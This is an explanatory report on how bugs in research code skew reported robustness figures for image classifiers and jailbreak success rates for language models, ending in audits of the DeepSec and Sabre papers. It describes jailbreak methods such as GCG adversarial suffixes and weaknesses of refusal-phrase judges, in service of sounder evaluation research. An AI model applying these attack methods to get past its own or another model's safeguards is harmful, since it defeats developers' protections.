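# How implementation bugs in research code distort reported jailbreak and robustness results

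## How attack success and robustness are measured, and where code can go wrong

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers and language models. To attack an image classifier, someone alters a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords a request to a chatbot, or adds text to it, until the model produces material that its developer trained it to refuse. Papers in both fields report the percentage of the time that an attack worked or that a model withstood it.

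Those percentages come from research code, which can contain implementation bugs, places where a program does something other than what its authors intended or their paper describes. Many bugs stop the program, and someone fixes them. A silent bug gives a wrong result without a crash or error message, so the wrong percentage goes into the paper looking like any other.

### Image classifiers and robust accuracy

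*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common measure of change, no pixel value may move by more than ε. Several of the defences tested in the paper were claimed to hold at a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

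Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly while under attack. In its strict form:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min correct(x′, yᵢ), where the minimum runs over every x′ within ε of xᵢ

Here N is the number of test images, yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ, and correct(x′, yᵢ) is 1 if the classifier labels x′ as yᵢ and 0 otherwise. An image scores 1 only if the classifier labels every permitted variant of it correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the worst case is usually intractable to compute. Researchers therefore approximate it by running an attack, and they count an image as robust if the attack finds no mislabeled variant. This makes measured robust accuracy an upper limit on the real value. A better attack can lower the measurement, and a broken attack leaves it too high.

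The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest method that relies on gradients alone. It was still the standard benchmark attack eight years later, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The gradient here is a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number gives the direction in which a change to that pixel would raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

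xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. Π is the projection, which moves the image back inside the budget if the step takes it outside. The program loads the model, computes the gradient, updates the image, applies the projection and then checks the label.

Evaluation code may load and attack something other than the model the paper is about. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The defence's evaluators removed the compression from the model they attacked. Images that fool the model without compression may not fool the full model, so robust accuracy comes out too high.

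The gradient can be zero or meaningless, for instance because the model rounds its inputs (a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero). When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the updates don't change the image and the attack returns its starting point. A single wrong character in the update code can also make the attack fail. To produce any wrong label, an attack must raise the loss on the true label, but to produce a particular wrong label, it must lower the loss on that label. Code that confuses the two moves the image away from the intended mistake, which again makes the model look stronger than it is.

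A units error in the projection can make models look either less or more robust than they are. If a programmer enters a budget of 8, meaning 8 brightness levels, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack can change every pixel to any value, and every model looks completely vulnerable. A budget of 0.031 on images with pixel values from 0 to 255 allows almost no change, so every model looks nearly invulnerable.

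Pintor and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of the four most used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the final image of the run even when an earlier image had fooled the classifier and the final one did not, so a successful attack was recorded as a failure.

### Why a failed attack looks like a robust model

Most of these errors favour the defence, and they are hard to detect from PGD's output. A run that ends without a wrong label looks the same whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search failed to find one. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how researchers apply them. A researcher who has just built a defence also has little reason to suspect an error, since they were hoping the attack would fail.

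A model can also look robust when it is not, even if the code has no bugs. One cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how to defeat several defences, including one that keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point reveals almost nothing about the output a short distance away. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them.

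Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around it cut the accuracy of six to 9% or less, with each defence tested on its own, and partly defeated the seventh. One of the other two defences was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. They had reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the new tests found 47%. Before those tests, readers could not distinguish this defence from the ones that failed using the published percentages alone.

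Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented all thirteen of the defences they chose, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks tailored to them. They blamed poor evaluation methods rather than a lack of technical tools, so the thirteen failures should not be read as a count of bugs. Bugs and gradient masking can occur together, as they did in the Sabre defence, whose code a later section covers.

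### Language models and attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack counts as having worked. In the notation of Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a collection of harmful requests with a program for testing models on them, slightly simplified:

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ c( f(xᵢ, T), y )

Each xᵢ is one of N test cases, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and f(xᵢ, T) is the model's answer of up to T tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes as one number. The function c is the judge, a rule, classifier or language model that scores the answer 1 if it counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't.

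An attack on an image classifier can be checked by comparing the model's output with a known label. A paragraph of text has no such label, so the quality of the judge directly affects the score. Language models also lack a natural limit on how much an attacker can change the input, since a chatbot's user can type nearly anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a software toolbox for such tests, reports that researchers instead compare attacks by queries, time or computation, often at budgets that do not match.

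The evaluation harness, the program that runs the test, first formats the conversation. A chat model is trained on text in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the system prompt (the developer's instructions), the user's message and the answer begin. *Chat Templates*, from the documentation of the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, explains that users turn the template on with a flag. Anyone who forgets the flag tests the model on plain text. Users can also mistakenly add special tokens to text that already has them, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns hurts the model's performance. Neither mistake necessarily causes a crash. Either can raise or lower ASR, because a model outside its usual format may refuse less reliably or may produce answers too poor to count as harmful.

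Next the harness splits the formatted text into tokens. Many attacks manipulate tokens directly, but a real user can only type characters. Some token sequences never arise from typed text, because the tokenizer merges characters across the boundary between the attack's text and the surrounding text. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that even widely used attack code often fails to filter out these impossible sequences. No user could reproduce a success that depends on one, so counting it makes ASR too high.

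The next step is to search for a prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automates this search with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The program appends a suffix to the request and adjusts it to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses gradients to find single-token replacements that might help, measures the actual effect of a random batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

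The target has to match the model's actual output exactly, including invisible characters. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, begins its answers with a whitespace token. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against it on 100 requests, and ASR after 250 rounds was 63% when the target left out this token and 91% when the target included it. The error would have made the model appear to withstand 37 of the 100 requests instead of 9.

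When the harness generates the answers, it usually processes several requests of unequal length together in a batch, which can change the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary batching code gave the same 256-token answer as running each request alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the replacement code in *AdversariaLLM*. A changed answer may be more or less harmful, so this error, too, can move ASR up or down.

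The judge comes last, and in early papers it was a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it doesn't contain "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or any of some thirty similar strings, so a rambling non-answer passes. Later judges are classifiers trained for the purpose, or language models that follow written instructions or a scoring rubric. All of these judges count some failed attacks as successes, and these false positives inflate ASR directly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges, and even the best one counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set of answers as successes, and 3.9% in another. False positives inflate ASR more when an attack makes many attempts at each request. Different judges can also disagree about the same answers.

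### An invented example

Suppose an attack is run on 100 requests and succeeds on 40, so the correct ASR is 40%. If the code discards 15 of those successes, for example because it keeps only the last answer of each run, it reports 25% and the model looks safer than it is. If the code instead keeps every success but uses a lenient judge that counts a fifth of the 60 failures as successes, it adds 12 false successes and reports 52%, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. With both faults, the code reports 37% (25 + 12), which is nearly correct even though 27 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

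Mu's measurements show something close to this cancellation. In one set of 330 answers, human labels marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, running on a substitute language model, agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of its positive verdicts were right (its precision). Together with its other scores, these figures imply that the judge gave about 85 positive verdicts, 55 of them right and 30 wrong, and missed 18 successes. Despite these 48 errors, the ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%.

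*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against more than 6,000 human labels, proposes multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This gives exactly the right rate in the invented example (52% × 40/52 = 40%) because that judge missed no successful attacks. For the JailbreakBench judge, the same correction gives 17%, which is too low because precision doesn't account for the successful attacks a judge misses.

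### Bugs, choices and random variation

Discarding 15 successes is a bug, since nobody would intend it. The lenient judging may also be a bug, if the program misreads the judge's output and records a "no" as a "yes". But the researchers may have deliberately picked a judge with a broad definition of success, and readers can allow for that if the paper names the judge. Even when the code is correct, an undisclosed choice can spoil a comparison between papers as thoroughly as a bug can.

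For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the answer length T alone could shift ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier papers, which had not standardised T. A longer answer can only add refusal phrases, so a short cut-off makes the attack look more successful.

Some cases are borderline, such as the choice of chat template. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a careful researcher might use, and ASR ranged from 71% to 85% among those with a system prompt. The highest figure came with the default chat template in Hugging Face's library, while the template that Meta recommends gave 77%. *AdversariaLLM* lists templates that differ from the developer's among the faults it corrects. Under the definition used here, applying the Hugging Face template is a bug if the paper specifies Meta's, but an undisclosed choice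 if the paper mentions no template.

Results can also vary by chance, without a mistake or a deliberate choice. Different hardware or batch sizes can alter a model's answers slightly, and some templates insert the current date, so the same test sends the model different text on different days. Results also depend on which requests are tested. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. For 40 successes in 100, the same calculation gives roughly 30% to 50%. A bug that shifted the rate by five points would therefore be hard to detect by comparing two papers that tested different sets of requests. It is much easier to detect when someone fixes the code and reruns the same requests, because the only randomness left is in the search and the answers.

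## Surveys of bugs in machine learning code

Researchers who survey software bugs collect fault reports and code changes from the code-hosting site GitHub and questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, then sort the bugs by cause and effect. The surveys below indicate which mistakes recur in machine learning code and how many raise no error. None of them examines attack code or evaluation harnesses separately, so they give no estimate of how many published robustness figures are wrong.

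### Programs built on deep learning libraries

*An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. Of these, 87 came from Stack Overflow questions and 88 from the histories of 11 GitHub projects. The researchers reproduced 151. In 112 cases (64%) the program raised an error. Another 40 programs (23%) ran but gave poor accuracy or other unexpected output, and 9 ran too slowly. The remaining 14 bugs had no known symptom, in some cases because a programmer had spotted the mistake by reading the code.

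The most common cause, with 44 bugs, was a new version of TensorFlow that no longer accepted the old way of calling a function. Unsuitable parameters or model structures caused 38 bugs, and misuse of library functions caused 33. The version bugs all raised errors, but bugs that gave poor results without raising an error came mainly from unsuitable parameters or model structures.

A year later, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) extended the method to five libraries in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*. They found 415 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 555 in 500 GitHub commits (recorded code changes). Of the Stack Overflow bugs, 66% crashed the program and 12% made it behave wrongly without any error or warning. The most common type, at 26%, was badly formatted or uncleaned data. Data preparation accounted for 32% of the bugs, training for 27% and the choice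 of model for 23%.

In one of their examples, a programmer converted the pixel values in a picture of a handwritten digit from decimals between 0 and 1 to whole numbers. This turned every value below 1 into 0, so the picture came out black. Anyone who displays the picture will see the mistake, but an evaluation program with the same line of code would pass black pictures to the classifier and print only a percentage.

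These shares depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Version changes caused 9% of the Stack Overflow bugs in the TensorFlow sample but 41% of the GitHub bugs. For the Keras library, Islam and colleagues found 7% and 51%. They still concluded that the two sources follow similar patterns, because for nearly all categories a statistical test found no significant difference. But the test compared only five libraries from each source, too few to detect anything except a very large and consistent gap.

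Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, added interviews. They read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, 149 of which described a fault specific to deep learning, and then spoke to 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied another 226 examples. They arranged the faults as a tree with five main branches:

- the model, meaning its type, its layers and their properties
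- tensors (the arrays of numbers that a network works on) and other inputs, when their shape or format is wrong
- training, which includes data preparation, settings such as the learning rate, and testing
- the use of graphics processors
- calls to the library

The branches end in 92 specific faults, 27 of which came only from the interviews. Interviewees mentioned missing data preparation 22 times, compared with 11 times in the written sources, and wrong data preparation 15 times, compared with 2. None of them mentioned wrong use of a library function, which appeared 10 times in the written sources. The two sources probably differ because people post questions about code that fails to run, while in conversation they also recall bugs that took up weeks of their time. One interviewee had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position in the array, and said of the program, "I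 actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

To check the tree, the researchers surveyed 21 other developers. For 13 of the tree's 15 groups of faults, at least half of the developers had encountered that kind of fault. The share was 86% for data preparation and 60% for validation and testing, which includes badly chosen metrics and faulty splits between training and test data.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), which studies bugs that researchers plant on purpose, still uses the tree to sort real faults. The tree has a large gap for robustness research because Humbatova and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong stopping condition in a loop. Of 100 randomly chosen GitHub items that they checked before filtering, 97 were unrelated to the use of a deep learning library. The PGD bug described earlier, in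 which the code returned the last image of a run instead of a successful one, is an ordinary programming error, so the tree doesn't cover it.

### Silent bugs inside the libraries

Correct research code can still give a wrong result if a library it uses has a bug. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) is a study of such bugs in Keras, by then TensorFlow's main programming interface. Three reviewers went through 1,168 closed bug reports and kept 77 that described silent bugs that someone had reproduced and the developers had fixed.

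Of the 77 bugs, 30% were wrong calculations, 21% were wrong or ignored parameters, 19% were misleading messages, and 13% changed a model when it was saved and reloaded. The rest involved arrays of the wrong shape, slow running or a wrong model structure. The researchers also rated each bug on a four-level scale, from cosmetic faults to faults that change the model's results. They gave the most severe rating to 13 of the 23 wrong calculations and 6 of the 10 save-and-reload bugs.

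In one report, a user set the learning rate, the size of each training step, to 0, which should have frozen the model. The library ignored the new setting, and a value that should have stayed at 0.90 fell to 0.005 over the next ten steps. In another, a small model's accuracy fell from 100% before saving to 50% after reloading, which is chance level for its two-class task.

In a third bug, Keras averaged the mean losses of the batches without weighting them by size, even when the last batch was smaller. If a batch of two examples had a mean loss of 10 and the one remaining example had a loss of 9, Keras reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The same mistake would distort an attack success rate. If an attack succeeds on 32 of the 64 requests in one batch and 9 of the 36 in the next, the true rate is 41%, but the average of the two batch rates is 37.5%.

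Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, built on these categories and arrived at nine. Three cover results that change with the way the same code runs:

- on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor
- line by line or compiled in advance
- line by line or compiled during the run

Wrong gradients and wrong outputs each have their own category. The categories for slow running, misleading messages and save-and-reload faults come from the Keras study, and the ninth category covers all other bugs. The researchers' tool, TransFuzz, adapts known bugs into tests of similar functions. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, another widely used library, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years.

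### Software that trains and runs language models

Jailbreak tests on open models often use an inference engine, a program that loads a trained language model and generates its answers efficiently. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled closed bug reports from five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and sorted 929 bugs by six symptoms and 28 causes. More than 35% of the bugs did not crash the engine, but some of these caused hangs, slow running or visible feature failures, so the share of silent bugs must be smaller.

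Liu and colleagues suggest five signs testers could use to recognise faulty output: garbled characters, incoherent meaning, inconsistent answers, abnormal length and repeated passages. These signs would help catch an engine that produces nonsense, but a bug that made a model refuse slightly less often, while still writing fluent English, might show none of them.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in software that spreads a model over many processors. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behaviour and failed installations. In one bug, the code that supplied prompts kept loading the same ones. If this happened in a jailbreak test, the reported sample size would include repeated requests as separate cases. In another, repeated runs with the same input and random seed gave different results,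 which a researcher could easily mistake for ordinary random variation. Of the fixes, 48% changed no more than ten lines.

The most direct evidence on silent errors comes from *EKKA*, in which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 of them from vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, and analysed the 70 whose reports were closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with answers that still looked normal. Of the causes, 30.6% were faults in the engine's logic, 25.5% were faults in the code or configuration of a particular model, including its chat template, and 24.5% were faults in the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. The remaining 19.4% were limits of numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic.

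One of these errors lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. vLLM gave no warning, and its developers spent months on wrong explanations before tracing the error to a misuse of sliding-window attention, which limits how much of the preceding text the model uses at each step. Surveys rarely connect a bug to a benchmark score in this way. HellaSwag measures ability, though, so the score cannot be used to tell whether the damaged model would have been easier or harder to jailbreak.

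### Where these bugs could enter a robustness evaluation

Six kinds of error recur across the surveys under various names. The table below matches them to the steps of a robustness evaluation. The mapping is original to this report, and the last column lists plausible effects that none of the surveys measured.

| Category | Example from the surveys | Step it could affect | Possible effect on the reported figure |
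|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Pixel values rounded down to 0 (Islam and colleagues); the same prompts loaded repeatedly (Yu and colleagues) | Loading and scaling images; loading the list of requests | The attack works on the wrong images, or the test covers fewer requests than stated |
| Model interface | Accuracy lost on reloading (Tambon and colleagues); misconfigured chat template (Gu and colleagues) | Loading the model and its defence; formatting the conversation | The figure describes a different model from the one in the paper |
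| Wrong or ignored parameter | A learning rate of 0 that had no effect (Tambon and colleagues) | Setting the perturbation budget, step size, number of steps or answer length | The attack is weaker or stronger than stated |
| Numerical error | Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic (Gu and colleagues) | Computing gradients; generating answers | A misdirected attack makes the model look robust; changed answers move ASR either way |
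| Version mismatch | Functions that no longer accept old calls (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) | Installing libraries; rerunning older code | Usually a crash; otherwise, two runs of the same code disagree |
| Scoring | An average that ignored batch size (Tambon and colleagues) | Judging answers and computing the final rate | The figure is wrong even though every attack ran correctly |

The TensorFlow sample may understate the danger of version mismatch, which looks like the least dangerous category in the table because every example in the sample stopped the program. A new version that changes a default value but keeps the function's name and arguments raises no error, and users are much less likely to report it.

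The surveys offer the least evidence on scoring bugs, because they deal mainly with building, training and running models. In one clear case from the TensorFlow sample, a programmer was training a model to sort examples into two classes, and accuracy would not rise above 69%. About 69% of the examples belonged to one class, so the programmer suspected that the model was giving the same answer every time, and tried different training methods, loss functions and batch sizes. The bug was in the lines that computed accuracy, which used the network's raw outputs instead of outputs converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

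### Why silent bugs are hard to detect

That programmer had a clue, because 69% matched a known property of the data. Someone measuring a new attack on a new model usually has no such clue. Testing a program requires an independent statement of the right output, which software engineers call an oracle. An oracle is easy to provide for a function that sorts a list, but hard to provide for an attack success rate, because the experiment is run to find that rate.

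As Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2018, a classifier without bugs still mislabels some images, so one wrong label doesn't show that the code has a bug. The programmers in their sample therefore watched overall accuracy, and suspected a bug if it was lower than they expected or stopped improving. This method fails when nobody knows what accuracy to expect. It also fails when the network trains well despite the bug. In a few cases, a model trained with faulty code still reached good accuracy, and only code review revealed the bug.

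Of the nine categories in the 2026 classification, only wrong gradients have a fully general oracle, or way to tell whether the output is correct. The tester changes an input slightly, measures how much the output changes and compares the result with the gradient that the code computed. This check is useful for attacks such as PGD and GCG, but it can't detect gradient masking. For example, a model that rounds its inputs has a true gradient of zero, so a computed gradient of zero passes.

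In three of the eight categories, results vary with how the code runs. A tester can use this as a partial oracle by running the code both ways and comparing the numbers, but the other five categories have no such check. Comparing results between processors, a standard technique in automated testing, would have missed 96% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch.

Another option is to compare the program with a trusted second version, as developers did in about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues analysed. This requires a second version and a way to decide which differences matter. Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026) met both problems in *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection*, a study of 301 bugs in compilers for tile programs, a kind of graphics-processor code that works on blocks of data. Many of the frameworks have no equivalent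 version that runs on an ordinary processor. When two outputs differ, the cause may be a bug or harmless rounding. Some of the bugs appear only for arrays of particular sizes, so a quick test on a convenient size misses them.

A newly published attack is in a similar position, because the original code is often the only implementation. Researchers have tried to automate part of the search for silent bugs. A later section covers their tools and test sets, including torchtest2, scicode-lint and BuggyMLE.

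### What the surveys cannot show

Every bug in a survey of reports, commits or interviews is one that somebody noticed. Most of the researchers also required a closed report, and some required a confirmed fix, because an open report may turn out to be a user's misunderstanding. But this requirement excludes silent bugs more than any other kind, since a wrong percentage is harder to notice than a crash. The true share of silent bugs is therefore probably higher than the published shares. The long-lived PyTorch bugs support this, because they had been in a widely used library for years before anyone used a tool to look for them.

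The Keras study shows another sign of this selection bias. Tambon and colleagues asked 103 TensorFlow users which kinds of silent bug they had encountered. The most common answer, given by 55%, was slow running or high memory use, which accounts for only 5% of the collected bugs. Across the seven categories, the ranking by users' experience and the ranking by number of collected bugs had a correlation of −0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Seven categories are too few to read much into the negative sign, but the two rankings plainly do not agree. Tambon and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers fix the more damaging kinds of bug faster, and the repair times in their sample fit that explanation. A count of closed reports may therefore partly reflect what developers chose to fix first.

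Bug reports are also unreliable. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) cites an earlier study of reports about speed and accuracy problems in deep learning frameworks. In that study, 69% to 100% of closed reports, depending on the framework, were unclassified or had a title, label or content that did not match the actual bug. A survey that searches by label can miss these bugs. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from 313 commits that fixed bugs in two language model libraries, but it still includes only bugs that someone had found.

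Code written for a single paper is especially likely to be missing from these surveys. Humbatova and colleagues excluded GitHub projects with fewer than five contributors or fewer than 100 commits, as well as inactive and unpopular ones. Those rules exclude abandoned hobby projects, but they would also exclude much of the code that two or three researchers write for a paper and never touch again. Liu and colleagues excluded errors that users made when running an engine. That rule would exclude a researcher's failure to turn on the chat template, although the resulting ASR may be as wrong as one caused by a bug in the engine.

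The surveys provide little information about how much bugs change results. They record crashes and wrong results, or developers' ratings of how serious a type of bug seems. A top rating on the Keras scale means that the model's results changed, but it doesn't indicate by how much or whether anyone had published them. Measuring a bug's effect on a published figure requires finding the fault in the code behind that figure, correcting it and rerunning the experiment.

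## Audits of the code behind two published robustness studies

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and co-author of several of the evaluation papers cited above, audited the code behind two studies published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P). DeepSec, from 2019, is a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Sabre, from 2024, is a defence for image classifiers. In both papers, figures looked wrong before anyone opened the code. Carlini traced Sabre's errors to single lines of code. In DeepSec, he found one admitted coding mistake and several attacks that performed worse than they should have, but he did not find the lines responsible for the poor performance.

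### DeepSec's one-step attack

Ling, Ji and colleagues, who built DeepSec, wrote new versions of well-known attacks and defences so that one program could run them all. Several of the attacks succeeded much less often than they had in earlier papers, as Carlini pointed out in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019). The simplest of them was the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which is PGD reduced to one step as large as the whole budget:

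x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The FGSM formula has no random start, no separate step size and no stopping rule, so a programmer has few chances to get it wrong. DeepSec tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported a success rate of 30.4%. Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same trained model.

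Chance cannot explain the gap between the published success rate of 30.4% and 66%. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published rate is within one standard deviation of that mean, while 66% is almost five above it. DeepSec therefore correctly reported what its code printed, and anyone who reran the code to check the paper would have got a similar wrong number.

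The results also vary more between runs than expected. FGSM is deterministic, so it should give the same result every time on a fixed model and fixed images. Even if each run had used a new random sample of 1,000 images, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.5 points. Carlini does not explain the variation, but notes that it would make many of DeepSec's comparisons between attacks statistically insignificant.

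The critique also doesn't identify a faulty line in the FGSM code. When two programs that should compute the same formula disagree, at least one has a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or where. Checking the adversarial examples partly resolves this, and it doesn't require trusting the program that made them. Anyone can measure how far an image has moved from the original and see what label the model gives it. If both programs stay within the budget, the higher success rate is better evidence of how weak the model is. It doesn't quite prove that the stronger program implements FGSM correctly, because a programmer could have written a better attack by accident.

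A second attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), showed the same pattern. JSMA changes a small number of pixels by a large amount, and DeepSec reported that it succeeded 76% of the time when it could change a tenth of the pixels. Rerunning DeepSec's code gave 72.3%, but the CleverHans library's version, on which that code was based, reached 95% on the same network. To narrow down the problem, Carlini ran both programs on a solid black image, with each digit from 0 to 9 as the target. The two programs produced substantially different images. This rules out the dataset as the cause and leaves only the attack code, but it doesn't identify the faulty line.

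The evidence on two multi-step attacks is weaker. DeepSec reported success rates of 82.4% for PGD and 75.6% for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, where Mądry and colleagues had reported 100%. Carlini compared these figures with a published result instead of running a second implementation of the attacks on DeepSec's model, so differences between the models could account for some of the shortfall.

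### DeepSec's adversarial training

DeepSec also included a version of Mądry and colleagues' defence, which trains a classifier on new adversarial examples that PGD generates throughout training. Their training objective uses only the loss on the altered image, L(x′, y), but DeepSec's code also included the loss on the unaltered image, L(x, y). It used a much smaller network than Mądry and colleagues recommend, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec concluded that an older, weaker form of adversarial training worked better than the PGD version, which contradicted earlier results. Carlini suggests these differences were "possibly" the cause, but he did not correct them one at a time and retrain, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

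Carlini opened a discussion on DeepSec's GitHub page titled *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019). DeepSec's author replied there, admitting to having "carelessly mixed" unaltered and adversarial images and promising a fix. The author argued, however, that the mistake should not weaken the defence, because an unaltered image is within its own perturbation budget and is therefore a harmless extra training example.

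That reply does not account for the purpose of adversarial training, which is to search for the worst image within the perturbation budget and train on it. The unaltered image is rarely the worst, so including it in the loss takes some weight away from the worst case. Mądry joined the discussion and said his team had measured the effect and found that mixing unaltered and adversarial images generally produces less robust models.

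The small network and short training were deliberate, because DeepSec's author wanted every defence to use the same network and training settings and thought it unfair to tune each one for its best result. Carlini replied that the original paper listed the need for a large network as one of its three main contributions, so a version without one should not carry the method's name. Mądry largely sided with Carlini. He agreed that a fixed network and training time could be a valid basis for comparison, but wrote that the experimenter would then have to retune the other settings, and should not draw broad conclusions from a setup that could severely weaken one of the defences.

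The mixed loss is an implementation bug by the definition used here, because the author neither intended nor described it. The other two departures are choices, but they would also mislead a reader who saw only the method's name in a table.

### A disputed test and a misleading average

The largest disagreement was about the study's method rather than a bug. DeepSec made adversarial examples for an undefended model and then tested each defended model on the same images. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), another discussion on the project's page, Carlini objected that this measures only whether attacks transfer from one model to another. A real attacker would target the defended model directly.

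The author replied that the paper had stated this limit at the start of its second section, where it describes an attacker "not aware of defenses that might be deployed". He added that an attack tailored to each defence depends heavily on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best one possible. The second point is true, but it is a reason to make weaker claims about the defences rather than to run a weaker test. Carlini asked the authors to repeat the limit in the abstract and wherever they drew a general conclusion. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access to the model.

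DeepSec's arithmetic was correct, but its way of counting put two attacks in the wrong order. It tested each attack on a defended model using only the images with which that attack had already fooled the undefended one. Against adversarial training, an attack that takes one step toward the label the classifier considers least likely succeeded on 39% of 134 images, or about 52. The version that takes many such steps looked much weaker because its rate was 16.3%, but it was tested on all 1,000 images and succeeded on 163.

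The conference included Carlini's critique among its posters in 2019. According to the *DEEPSEC* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's code was last changed on 21 May 2019, about two months after Carlini's final comment on the training bug. The entry listed 15 issues as still open in August 2024. It is unclear whether the changes include the promised correction.

### Impossible figures in the Sabre paper

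Five years later the same conference accepted *Sabre*, by Diallo and Patras (2024), a defence that filters each image to remove adversarial noise and reconstructs it before passing it to the classifier. This time, readers could see that something was wrong without consulting earlier papers, because two of the results were impossible, as Carlini explained in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024).

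*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's technical account of the case, puts Sabre's reported accuracy on MNIST at 92.66% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. GPT-4 read that number off a graph in the Sabre paper, and Carlini checked the reading. His blog post says only that the figure was over 60%. The difference hardly matters, because the true accuracy cannot be much above 10%.

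The proof uses a solid grey image, g, in which every pixel has the value 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel in any image differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore replace every image in the test set with g. The classifier must then give the same label to all of them, since they are now identical, and it can be right only for the images that really have that label. In the notation used earlier:

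robust accuracy ≤ (1/N) · Σᵢ correct(g, yᵢ) ≤ share of the most common label

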